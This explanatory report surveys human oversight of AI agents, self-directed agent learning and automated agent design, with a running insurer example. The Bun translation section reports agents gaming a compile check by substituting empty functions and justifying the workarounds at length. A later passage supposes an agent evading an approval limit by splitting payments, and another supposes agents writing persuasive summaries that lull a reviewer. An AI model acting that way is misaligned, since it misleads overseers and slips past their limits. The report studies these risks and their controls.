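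Fatigue is one reason people miss errors. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe another, *automation bias*, which is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. The insurer's handler might calculate $7,000 on her own but accept $7,500 if that figure is already on her screen. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The developers also assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which check small parts of a program automatically.

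### Bainbridge's irony and the overseer's skill

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes a related problem. The more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises the work or keeps track of what is happening, so the operator is poorly prepared to take over when the system fails. At the insurer, the agents settle ordinary claims and the handler sees the large ones. She learned to judge large claims by settling ordinary ones herself, but a handler hired after the system went live would never have had that practice.

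Mitchell and colleagues extend this idea to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than a person can read them, so the person relies on shortcuts, such as trusting fluent writing. Because supervisors do less of the work themselves, they lose skill and lose track of what the agent is doing, which makes them worse at judging its later requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the decline could then affect the agent too, because developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate their systems. If tired people approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training may produce more of those and fewer that invite scrutiny.

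The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. Anthropic's testers did worse as a session went on, which supports the claim about fatigue but cannot show a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues base the claim about skill on research into other kinds of automation, users' own accounts and early studies of chatbots. One of those studies found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is very different from supervising an agent. The effect on training is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it in a deployed agent. If the claim about skill is right, many people are exposed to the problem, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

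One of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues consider is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a plan in progress. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The Claude Code data suggest some adaptation, since experienced users interrupt more, but the number of interruptions does not show whether they stopped the right actions.

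Others think tools that provide better explanations and logs would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help. But explanations can be wrong, and reading them takes attention that a tired reviewer lacks. A better interface also can't supply expertise the reviewer doesn't have. Auto mode complicates this reply because it is a tool and caught far more than the testers did. However, it took over the review rather than making the human reviewers better.

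Mitchell and colleagues reject the broadest objection, that agents aligned well enough to reliably do what people intend will not need oversight. They answer that nobody has demonstrated such alignment, that regulations already require oversight, and that any system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail. They think training on human preferences is not enough, because people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when those answers make them less sceptical. The insurer's case supports their main point, because an agent with exactly the right aims would still have subtracted $500 on 2 June if nobody had given it the new policy form.

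### Remedies and their cost in time

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the supervisor's job, including planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. The insurer could put invented claims with the old deductible in the handler's queue and give her a break or more training if she missed them. It would need many such claims to estimate her catch rate accurately. If she caught eight out of ten, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this testing is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results against employees.

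In batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all the changes together. This could have helped the insurer on 2 June, when the system overpaid small water claims that the handler never saw. A list of that morning's payments, with each deductible next to the date of the damage, would have shown the same error on line after line. Magentic-UI moves some of the review to the start by having the user and the agent agree on a plan, so the user can watch the work less closely afterward. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, which gives some indirect support to both approaches.

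Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and doing it alone. If a claims handler settled every tenth claim without AI, she would keep her skills and produce an independent answer to compare with the system's. Separation of roles means the person who approves the work does not benefit from approving it. An insurer that paid its handlers a bonus for every claim they closed would give them an incentive to approve the system's answers without checking them.

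Most of these ideas come from research on earlier forms of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on how they work with agents. Many of the ideas also take up the supervisor's time, which lowers fan-out. If a careful check takes eight minutes instead of four, plus two minutes to regain context, the supervisor in the earlier example can manage 20 / 10 + 1 = 3 agents instead of about four. Batch review can recover some of that time, because a supervisor who reads three related results in one sitting regains context only once. The same arithmetic applies when people review an agent's proposed changes to itself.

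### When a machine can check the result

In several projects, one person has directed far more than three or four agents. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Dozens of Claude agents wrote a simplified version of it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Over 11 days, they produced 13 million lines of code and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave them occasional high-level instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon.

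Peng could know that the proof was correct without reading 13 million lines because Lean rejects any step that does not follow, regardless of how carefully the supervisor checks. Lean alone cannot establish that the agents proved the intended theorem, so another program compared their final statement with the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs.

Keeping the agents organised was harder. In the first attempts, they lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform that tracks dependencies between theorems, according to the platform's developers at Columbia University's DAPLab (2026). Agents could use it to find their next task, so Peng did not have to assign every one.

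*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them. They started with 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the earlier project, and a grader checked each proof they submitted. Checking the proofs could not reveal what else the agents had done, so the experiment needed separate safety controls. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor later reviewed the team's actions.

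The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, took much more of one person's attention. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with up to 64 agents working at once. If he had divided his time equally among 64 agents, each would have received less than a minute an hour. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, far more than anyone could read. He relied instead on Bun's existing test suite, which makes about a million checks, and on at least two other agents that looked for faults in each change.

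Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on rules for the translation, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. For most of the 11 days, he monitored the agents' output. When something went wrong, he changed their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. When he asked for code that would compile, meaning that the computer could turn it into a runnable program, the agents replaced some of the faulty functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Checking that code compiles takes little effort, but a function that does nothing can pass. The test suite was a better check because it tested what the program did.

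Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since June 2026, and "barely anyone noticed", according to the software developer Willison (2026). Willison puts the cost at around $165,000 at standard prices. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is another company account, but the release did expose the new code to many users. In a similar project, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a 100,000-line compiler without active human intervention. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, a demanding test that does not require anyone to read the code.

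One person can supervise the most work when results are easy to check. In these projects, automatic checks reduced the human attention needed for each piece of work to almost nothing, but much of the checking relied on work other people had already done. Mathematicians and programmers had built Lean and Mathlib, and Bun's developers had written its tests for the Zig version.

Some of the insurer's work could be checked just as easily. A short program could compare every deductible with the policy form in force on the date of the damage, so one handler could oversee thousands of those calculations. Judging from a photograph whether a leak lasted ten days or three weeks is harder to automate, so she would still have to examine some of those claims herself. The program would also need the new deductible on 1 June. Until someone updated it, it would approve every payment based on the old $500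 deductible and flag the correct ones as errors.

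## What is the case for agents that direct their own learning?

An agent that updates itself could take over some of the work of the insurer's engineer. But people usually design the updating process too, choosing which cases the agent learns from, what it may change and how to measure whether the change helped. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that agents should make more of these decisions themselves. It is a position paper, which defends a view instead of reporting an experiment, and it appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

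### Who decides what the agent learns

*Metacognition* means thinking about one's own thinking or learning. Liu and van der Schaar give the example of an athlete taking up a new sport. She knows she has good endurance but poor agility, so she plans drills that start with the basics. She tracks how many of her passes succeed, and she looks for a coach when practising alone stops helping. Her metacognition has three parts: knowledge of her abilities and of ways to learn, planning, and evaluation of the results.

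Liu and van der Schaar call an AI agent's metacognition *extrinsic* when people do this work themselves or write a fixed program to do it, and *intrinsic* when the agent does it. It is extrinsic if the insurer's engineer programs the policy lookup agent to collect the claims handler's corrections and turn them into a new rule every Friday. With intrinsic metacognition, the agent might notice that most corrections concern water damage and practise on old water damage claims. It would choose whether to write a rule or a script, and try something else if the corrections kept coming.

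Liu and van der Schaar argue that most self-improving agents learn through fixed procedures designed by people, and that these procedures stop working for two reasons. First, tasks change. A procedure that trains a model on its own correct answers works for arithmetic, where a program can look up the answer, but it may be useless for learning fine motor skills. Second, the agent outgrows the procedure. For example, a model can become better at producing answers than at checking them, so training that relies on the model's own checks stops helping.

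Liu and van der Schaar also argue that language models already have many of the abilities they would need to manage their own learning. In studies they cite, models sorted mathematics problems by the skills required and picked out useful training examples. The paper also lists evidence against this, including models that misjudge whether they can do a task or are confused about which tools they have. Liu and van der Schaar point out that people misjudge their own learning too, but that doesn't make the models' judgements more reliable.

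Even if all of this is true, an engineer could revise the procedure instead of the agent. The agent has to do it only if people would need to step in too often or would do it worse. Leaving the insurer's learning procedure to an engineer would cost little if it needed a day's work twice a year. But if every new policy form required a new procedure, the insurer would be back to the configuration work it was trying to avoid.

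### STaR, Voyager and Generative Agents

Liu and van der Schaar illustrate their case with three systems, in which the agents had increasing control over what they learned.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, GPT-J, on its own reasoning. The model attempted each question in a training set and wrote out its steps. A program kept only the reasoning that led to correct answers. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on that reasoning, had the new model attempt the questions, and repeated the process.

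The loop eventually stalled, because the model learned nothing from questions it got wrong. The researchers gave it the correct answers to those questions and asked it to reason backwards to a justification. They removed the hint before training, so that the model appeared to have solved the question unaided. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 72.5%, nearly matching the 73.0% of a trained model 30 times larger.

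GPT-J wrote the reasoning, but people made almost every decision about its learning. They supplied the questions, the correct answers and ten worked examples, and they set the training schedule. They also noticed the stall and came up with the hints, the kind of work Liu and van der Schaar would like agents to do.

The agent in the second system chose its own tasks. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make increasingly advanced tools. The software gave GPT-4 the agent's inventory, its surroundings and its past successes and failures, and GPT-4 proposed a suitable next task. GPT-4 then wrote a program to carry out the task and revised the program when it failed. Another instance of GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete, and the system saved successful programs in a library of skills for later use. If the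 agent was still stuck after four rounds, it moved on to a different task.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items in Minecraft, 3.3 times as many as the agents that Wang and colleagues compared it with. When they had it choose tasks at random, it found 93% fewer. Random choice is a weak comparison, though, because many tasks need materials from earlier ones. A task list written by a person is a better comparison, and it also did worse than Voyager's own choices, but it took no account of what the agent was carrying or where it was. Part of Voyager's advantage may therefore have come from responding to its situation, which a program written by people could also do. Voyager also sometimes chose impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword, which does not exist in the game.

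Voyager decided what to learn, but it used the same cycle of proposing, coding, checking and storing for every task and had no way to replace that cycle if it stopped working.

*Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes the third system, which simulates people living in a small town in the style of the game The Sims. Each agent records what happens to it, draws general conclusions from those records and retrieves the relevant ones when it acts. An agent might conclude that it has become interested in academic research and plan its later days around that. The system's designers built this cycle, which *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (2023) divides into memory, retrieval, reflection, planning and action. They were trying to produce believable behaviour, so the experiment does not show whether agents that reflect like this get better at solving problems.

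Liu and van der Schaar see a pattern across the three systems, in which agents with more control over their learning make more sustained progress, especially in the variety of what they learn. They call these observations "preliminary" and ask for systematic studies. The systems differed in their models, purposes and measures of success, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of self-direction. A fair test would keep the model, tasks and computing budget the same and change only who makes the decisions. Voyager's comparison with the handwritten task list comes closest, but it tests only the choice of tasks.

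### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives an older, more general reason to expect hand-designed procedures to lose eventually to more general methods. It describes a pattern that occurred several times in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a system, which helps at first. Later, progress levels off, and a more general method that uses far more computation overtakes it. Sutton expects general methods to keep winning because computation keeps getting cheaper. He says two of them, search (trying many possibilities) and learning, seem to improve indefinitely with more computation.

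Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, the same thing happened in Go, with programs that used search and also learned by playing against themselves. Sutton describes similar changes in computer vision and in speech recognition, where statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

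Anthropic built context resets for one model and dropped them for the next, which fits this pattern. But Sutton's argument only partly supports Liu and van der Schaar. He recommends building in "meta-methods" that can discover things, and people designed the successful ones. STaR's loop is arguably such a method, since it contains very little knowledge about any particular question. The history Sutton describes is a good reason to let a system learn its own strategies, but a weaker reason to let it redesign its learning process.

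His game examples also had exact rules and a clear winner, so a program could play millions of games and know the result of each. The insurer cannot run millions of trials to learn what it costs to repair a flooded kitchen.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, apply similar reasoning to language models. They argue that human-written data that can still improve strong models is running out, and that agents will soon outgrow any fixed procedure for generating more. They conclude that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

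Silver and Sutton also want to judge an agent's ideas by their results. If an expert rates an idea before anyone has tried it, the agent can't learn strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. They prefer *grounded rewards*, which measure what happens after the idea is tried. For example, a report from someone who ate a cake is better evidence of how it tastes than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

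Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, goes further and trains agents without any human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* agrees that agents need to learn from events after training, but objects that people also learn much from one another through language. For example, telling the insurer's policy lookup agent about the new deductible would be much easier than having it learn by making mistakes and being corrected.

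### Human choices at a higher level

People remain involved even when an agent makes more of the decisions. Voyager chose its own tasks, but Wang and colleagues wrote its overall goal, to discover "as many diverse things as possible". *VoyagerVision* (2025) reports that the instructions for choosing tasks also focused on collecting resources, from wood up to diamond. A different goal, such as building attractive houses, would have led to different tasks and a different library of skills.

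Silver and Sutton's proposal has the same structure. If a user asked for help getting fitter, a neural network would turn that goal into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The user's satisfaction would then be used to adjust the network. Someone still has to choose which signals the network can use and decide that satisfaction is the right final measure.

Liu and van der Schaar address part of this problem in a footnote, where they ask whether an agent's reflection on its learning is really its own if a person programmed it to reflect. They answer that people set up every agent, so what matters is who makes the decisions during learning. This definition is workable, and under it "intrinsic" does not imply freedom from human goals.

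Moving human choices to a higher level can still save work, because goals change less often than procedures. The insurer's forms may change every month, but its obligation to pay what each policy covers does not. That obligation is hard to turn into something the agent can measure, though. If the insurer told its agents to minimise the number of corrections by the handler, they could succeed by getting more claims right, or by writing such persuasive summaries that she stopped looking for errors. The measure would also leave out every small claim, since she sees only payments above $5,000. A badly chosen measure affects everything the agents learn, so its effects spread further than those of an engineer's mistake in one rule, which are limited to the claims that use it.

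The same difficulty weakens the argument about changing tasks. STaR could not learn to judge water damage from photographs unless someone supplied the right answers, and an agent that chose its own learning method would also need some sign of whether it was right. Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that reliable feedback is often missing when agents invent their own tasks. They suggest substitutes, such as using language models as judges, but say it is unknown how well learning from such feedback works over the long term.

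### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

Liu and van der Schaar wrote in 2025 that few, if any, systems changed how they learned in response to results. Better evidence has since appeared on a closely related ability. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested models for what they call *experimental research taste*, the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them.

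TasteVal has eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test proposes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent carries it out and reports the results. The model then proposes the next experiment. Every run uses the same coding agent and has 40 hours of computing time on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had the same coding agent and computing time but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the model is compared with the best of their attempts.

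The main measure is a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach it

If the model takes 20 hours to reach the score the expert has after the full 40, the multiplier is 40 / 20 = 2. Jaffe and Sherburn average the results over six runs per task and then over the tasks. A direct comparison with the expert ignores how far a model gets beyond the expert's best score, so they compare the newest models with an earlier one, Claude Opus 5.0, and convert the result to the human scale.

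Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It is probably better than the experts at these tasks, though how much better is uncertain. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs, including their pay. The efficiency multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The recent gains are mostly in reaching good results sooner, since final scores have improved more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

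This is strong evidence that a model can direct a series of experiments when someone gives it a problem and a clear score. However, Opus 5.5 was improving other models and datasets, while its own weights and harness stayed the same. People had also chosen the problem and the measure of success, and they tend to keep those choices when an agent takes over the rest of the work.

Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, and Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts had been able to see their scores. In almost every run, the models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test. The older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and its tests often predicted the real score poorly.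 At the insurer, where no official score exists, building a good test would be a large part of self-directed learning.

The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much scores varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. An agent with this habit could easily modify itself and keep the change when the apparent improvement was only luck. If the handler made ten corrections one week and eight the next, the policy lookup agent might credit its latest rule for the drop when the claims had just been easier.

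None of the 540 submissions by models that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a wholly new component. Most adjusted or combined known methods. The experts' submissions contained no wholly new components either, so this result is weak evidence of a difference between models and people.

One variation of the experiment suggests that a rule imposed by people can improve a model's own planning. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model began writing down numerical predictions in advance and listing conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. The total cost rose by 53%.

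### Dividing control between people and agents

Liu and van der Schaar do not recommend leaving all learning decisions to the agent. An agent with complete control could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift from what people want, while complete human control would bring back the shortage of human time. They outline three ways to divide the work but do not test them.

Under *shared responsibility*, people and agents share oversight of the learning, each doing the part they do best. The insurer's agent could identify which kinds of claims get the most corrections, while the handler decides whether the agent's refusals are fair. This takes the handler's time and exposes her to approval fatigue.

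Under *hierarchical guidance*, people set the goals and limits, and the agent manages its learning within them. The insurer could let the agent revise its notes and scripts but not the $5,000 approval limit. The handler would have less to do each day, but the engineers would have to foresee ways around the limit. For example, an agent could learn to split a $7,000 payment into two of $3,500, which would evade the limit without changing it.

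In a *gradual handoff*, people start in control and give the agent more freedom as it proves capable, trustworthy and transparent. The amount of freedom then depends on evidence, but a good record on last year's claims may not predict how well the agent will handle a new kind of policy. Bainbridge's irony also applies, since people who have handed over the work may be too out of practice to take it back.

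Liu and van der Schaar think agents should learn by trial and error only in sandboxes until people have robust ways to monitor them and intervene. The insurer's agent could try new ways of estimating repair costs on copies of old claims, but not on the claims of customers who are waiting for money. Silver and Sutton are more willing to let agents learn in the world. They acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to intervene, but they also see a safety benefit, because an agent that keeps learning could notice when its behaviour worries people and change it.

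Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues take a harder line in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). Mitchell and Ghosh also co-wrote the 2026 paper on how oversight degrades the overseer. The 2025 paper ranks AI systems in five levels of autonomy, from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to one that creates and runs new code. It weighs the benefits and risks at each level for values such as privacy, security and safety. They conclude that risks to people grow as people give up control, and find no clear benefit in full autonomy that would justify those risks.

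One argument for human oversight is that errors accumulate, because an agent can act on its own mistake and then build on the result. Another is that guardrails cover only what their designers thought of, and an agent that writes its own code can create processes outside them. In a 1980 false alarm, computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error.

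The strongest case for full autonomy that Mitchell and colleagues consider is that highly capable general AI could help with problems such as climate change and hunger, and bring large economic gains. They reply that people should keep some control even over such a system. Their assessment draws on earlier research, news reports and product descriptions, and doesn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm. It supports caution about giving up control, but can't show where the risks begin to outweigh the benefits. In the 1980 case, people also had independent evidence to compare, which the insurer's handler lacks if she sees only the agent's own summary.

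The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints", and they favour semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. An agent that manages its own learning within firm human limits could qualify as semi-autonomous. Voyager wrote and ran its own code, but only inside a game and through a fixed set of commands. The remaining dispute is whether limits will hold as an agent becomes more capable. The five levels don't help much with that question because they classify systems by how they act, not by whether they change. A policy lookup agent that only wrote rules into its own memory would fall below the top level because it runs no new code, but one wrong rule about the deductible could affect every later water claim.

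## How can software design and rewrite agents in place of a human designer?

Voyager added skills to a harness that people had built. Other systems write the harness too, including the roles, prompts, tools and order of steps that the insurer's engineer writes by hand. Some search for a good design before release and then keep it fixed, while others train a pool of specialists and regroup them as tasks change. In the most ambitious systems, an agent rewrites its own code.

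All of these systems work by trial and error, using scores on test tasks to decide what to try next. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) describes such methods by their search space (the designs the software can express), search algorithm (how it picks the next design to try) and evaluation function (how it scores each design).

### Searching for a design before release

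Hu and colleagues call their method Meta Agent Search. A "meta agent", in their experiments GPT-4o, writes other agents as Python programs. The researchers gave it fewer than 100 lines of supporting code, so it only had to write one function that takes a task and returns an answer. The search runs as follows:

1. The researchers put hand-built designs and their scores into an archive. In one of these designs, several copies of a model debate the answer.
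2. The meta agent reads the archive, describes a new design and writes the code for it. It then reviews its work twice, looking for mistakes and checking that the design is new.
3. The software tests the new agent on a set of validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent has up to five attempts to repair it.
4. The software adds the agent and its score to the archive, and the meta agent starts on another design. This happens 25 or 30 times.

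One of the resulting agents answers science questions with four experts: a physicist, a chemist, a biologist and a generalist. Each expert answers the question, critics from the other three fields comment, each expert revises, and a final call produces one answer. That takes 4 + 12 + 4 + 1 = 21 calls to the model for every question.

Hu and colleagues ran both the hand-built and the new agents on GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, and tested them on questions that the search had not used.

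| Test | Best hand-built design | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (DROP, score out of 100) | 65.8 | 79.4 |
| School mathematics in several languages (MGSM) | 39.0% | 53.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU) | 65.9% | 69.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 31.6% | 34.6% |

The gains in reading and mathematics are large. The other two gains are about as big as the margin of error, which is roughly three points either way for each score.

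The comparison did not use equal compute. The search maximised accuracy alone, with no penalty for calling the model more often. The simplest hand-built design makes one call per question, compared with 21 for the science agent. The search was cheap, costing about $300 per run, or $500 for ARC, a set of visual puzzles.

The ARC results also show that a design's advantage can depend on the model used to find it. The agent that scored highest with GPT-3.5 reached 38.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, slightly below the 39.3% of a hand-built design. Another agent from the same search, with a simpler feedback mechanism, reached 48.3%. Like Anthropic's context resets, an automatically designed harness may need retesting when the model changes.

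El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested whether the archive helps by varying which earlier designs the meta agent could see. On held-out questions from the same four tests, the resulting agents averaged 52.2% when the meta agent saw every earlier design (as in the original method), 55.9% when it saw only the seven designs it started with, and 55.2% when it saw the seven best so far. The best starting design averaged 49.0%. The search did improve on hand-built agents, but the meta agent did better when it could not see its own earlier work than when it saw all of it. This casts some doubt on the idea that each design builds on the discoveries before it. Generating many independent designs and keeping the best worked about as well as building on the best ones, though each figure averages only three runs.

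El and colleagues also calculated when a search pays for itself, using

total cost = cost of the search + number of cases × cost per case

and dividing by the number of correct answers. On DROP and MMLU, the new agents became cheaper per correct answer after about 15,000 cases. On the other two tests they never did, because their higher running costs outweighed the gain in accuracy.

Suppose the insurer's hand-built system costs 10 cents per claim and gets 80% of claims right, or 12.5 cents per correct claim. A $300 search finds a system that costs 10.5 cents per claim and gets 90% right. After 40,000 claims, the new system has cost $4,500, including the search, and settled 36,000 claims correctly, which matches the old system's 12.5 cents per correct claim. If the new system cost more than 11.25 cents per claim to run, it would never break even.

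This calculation counts only the cost of computing. If each wrong claim costs the insurer $500, ten fewer errors in the first hundred claims would save $5,000, which would easily cover the cost of the search. El and colleagues note that their measure is best suited to tasks whose answers can be reliably checked. The insurer's larger problem would be finding out whether the ten-point gain also occurs on real claims.

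*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) organises the search as a tree. Each point on the tree is a complete workflow, and the points branching from it are modified versions. The software usually builds on a workflow that scored well, but sometimes picks another or returns to the blank template to avoid getting stuck. A language model changes the workflow's code or prompts, then the software runs the new version several times and records whether the change helped. When the search returns to a workflow, the software shows the model which changes to it have already failed. The model can also use ready-made building blocks, such as a step that reviews and revises an answer.

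Across six benchmarks, AFlow did 5.7% better on average than hand-built methods. On some tasks, its workflows let smaller models beat GPT-4o at 4.55% of the running cost. One AFlow search with the recommended settings cost about $44, according to *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025).

EvoAgent, by Yuan and colleagues, borrows from biological evolution. It starts with an existing agent, has a language model create variants with different roles and skills (mutation), and keeps the suitable ones (selection). Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) say in *SwarmAgentic* that EvoAgent changes the agents but not the structure of their collaboration. They compared several methods on TravelPlanner, a benchmark where trip plans must satisfy a list of constraints. When prompted directly, GPT-4o satisfied all the constraints in 2.2% of its plans. EvoAgent raised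 this to 7.2%, Meta Agent Search to 8.9%, and their own method, SwarmAgentic, to 32.2%. About two-thirds of SwarmAgentic's plans still failed to satisfy all the constraints.

In this research, the benefits of better design remain hard to separate from those of more computation. *EvoMAS*, another evolutionary method, searches only over roles, prompts, choice of models and communication links, and more than 96% of its runs execute successfully. The paper attributes the method's gains to better structure rather than more computation, but it also describes using more computation per task to get better results as a core design principle.

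### Specialists that keep what they have learned

A workflow found by search treats every task the same way. Methods that design a new team for each request are more flexible, but they repeat the design work every time and then discard the result. *Automated Stateful Specialization for Adaptive Agent Systems* (Vu, Ayyanar and colleagues, 2026) describes ASpec, a system meant to avoid both problems.

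ASpec starts by finding its specialists. A language model called the Architect works through training questions and creates specialists by adding a professional identity and a set of working principles to a basic reasoning method. It drafts three versions of each, and another model call chooses among them. The Architect can also merge two specialists into one. If the pool exceeds ten, it must merge or remove specialists before creating more. Finally, the software selects up to five, favouring those that score well and differ from one another.

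These specialists then practise on training questions and keep notes on their experience. For example, a physics specialist's notes describe the mistake of using a wavefunction without normalising it (scaling it so that the probabilities add up to one) and include a rule to always normalise first. The software retrieves such a note when a similar question comes up.

Once the system is in use, a small neural network determines for each question whether to keep the current team or have the Architect assemble another. The same team can handle a series of physics questions, for example, while a medical question may require a new one. Vu and colleagues call this policy "retain-then-escalate". The Architect can regroup the specialists but can no longer add to the pool.

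On GPQA, ASpec raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 56.3% to 62.8%. DyLAN, a hand-built team in Vu and colleagues' results, scored 61.3%. ASpec's lead over the best hand-built design is therefore 1.5 points, or about seven questions on GPQA's main set of 448, not the 3.1 points they report. Averaged over five benchmarks, ASpec scored 69.6% and DyLAN 68.0%.

Vu and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed on GPQA.

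| Version of ASpec | Accuracy | Cost of answering the test |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 62.8% | $0.88 |
| Specialists without their notes | 61.4% | $0.94 |
| All specialists in one fixed team | 61.0% | $1.28 |
| Architect called for every question | 62.7% | $2.00 |
| No specialists | 57.4% | $2.26 |

The specialist roles matter most. The notes add only 1.4 points, and regrouping adds 1.8. The small neural network has little effect on accuracy but saves money by avoiding unnecessary calls to the Architect. Using ten specialists instead of five lowered accuracy to 60.9%, which Vu and colleagues attribute to each specialist getting less practice.

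Training ASpec cost $1.38, compared with $20.14 for AFlow on the same benchmark. Running it cost $0.88, close to the cost of two hand-built methods: sampling several answers and taking a vote ($0.85, with 57.1% accuracy) and a debate between models ($0.94, with 59.7%). ASpec does well against these methods at roughly equal cost. But Vu and colleagues do not give DyLAN's cost, so it is unclear whether ASpec beats the best hand-built team for the same money.

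### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for realistic software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether a change helps.

The meta agent in Meta Agent Search designs other agents but never changes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that solves programming tasks also edits its own code. It starts with one simple agent that has a command line and a file editor, and then repeats these steps:

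1. The software picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents that score well and have few children, but every agent has some chance of selection.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its code, which creates a child.
4. The software tries the child on 10 programming tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. In the main experiment, the top performers went on to a set of 200.
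5. A child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran 80 rounds. The success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems to fix in open-source Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Many of the improvements would be familiar to a programmer, such as viewing selected lines of a file, replacing one passage without rewriting the rest, and making several attempts and choosing the best.

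The final agent roughly matched the best open-source, human-designed agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, but trailed the best closed-source ones. On Polyglot, it beat Aider, a coding agent that people had developed and tested for more than a year. The comparisons used the same tasks but unequal compute. The starting agent was also deliberately basic, so the 30-point rise on SWE-bench is weak evidence of how much the method would improve a good hand-built harness.

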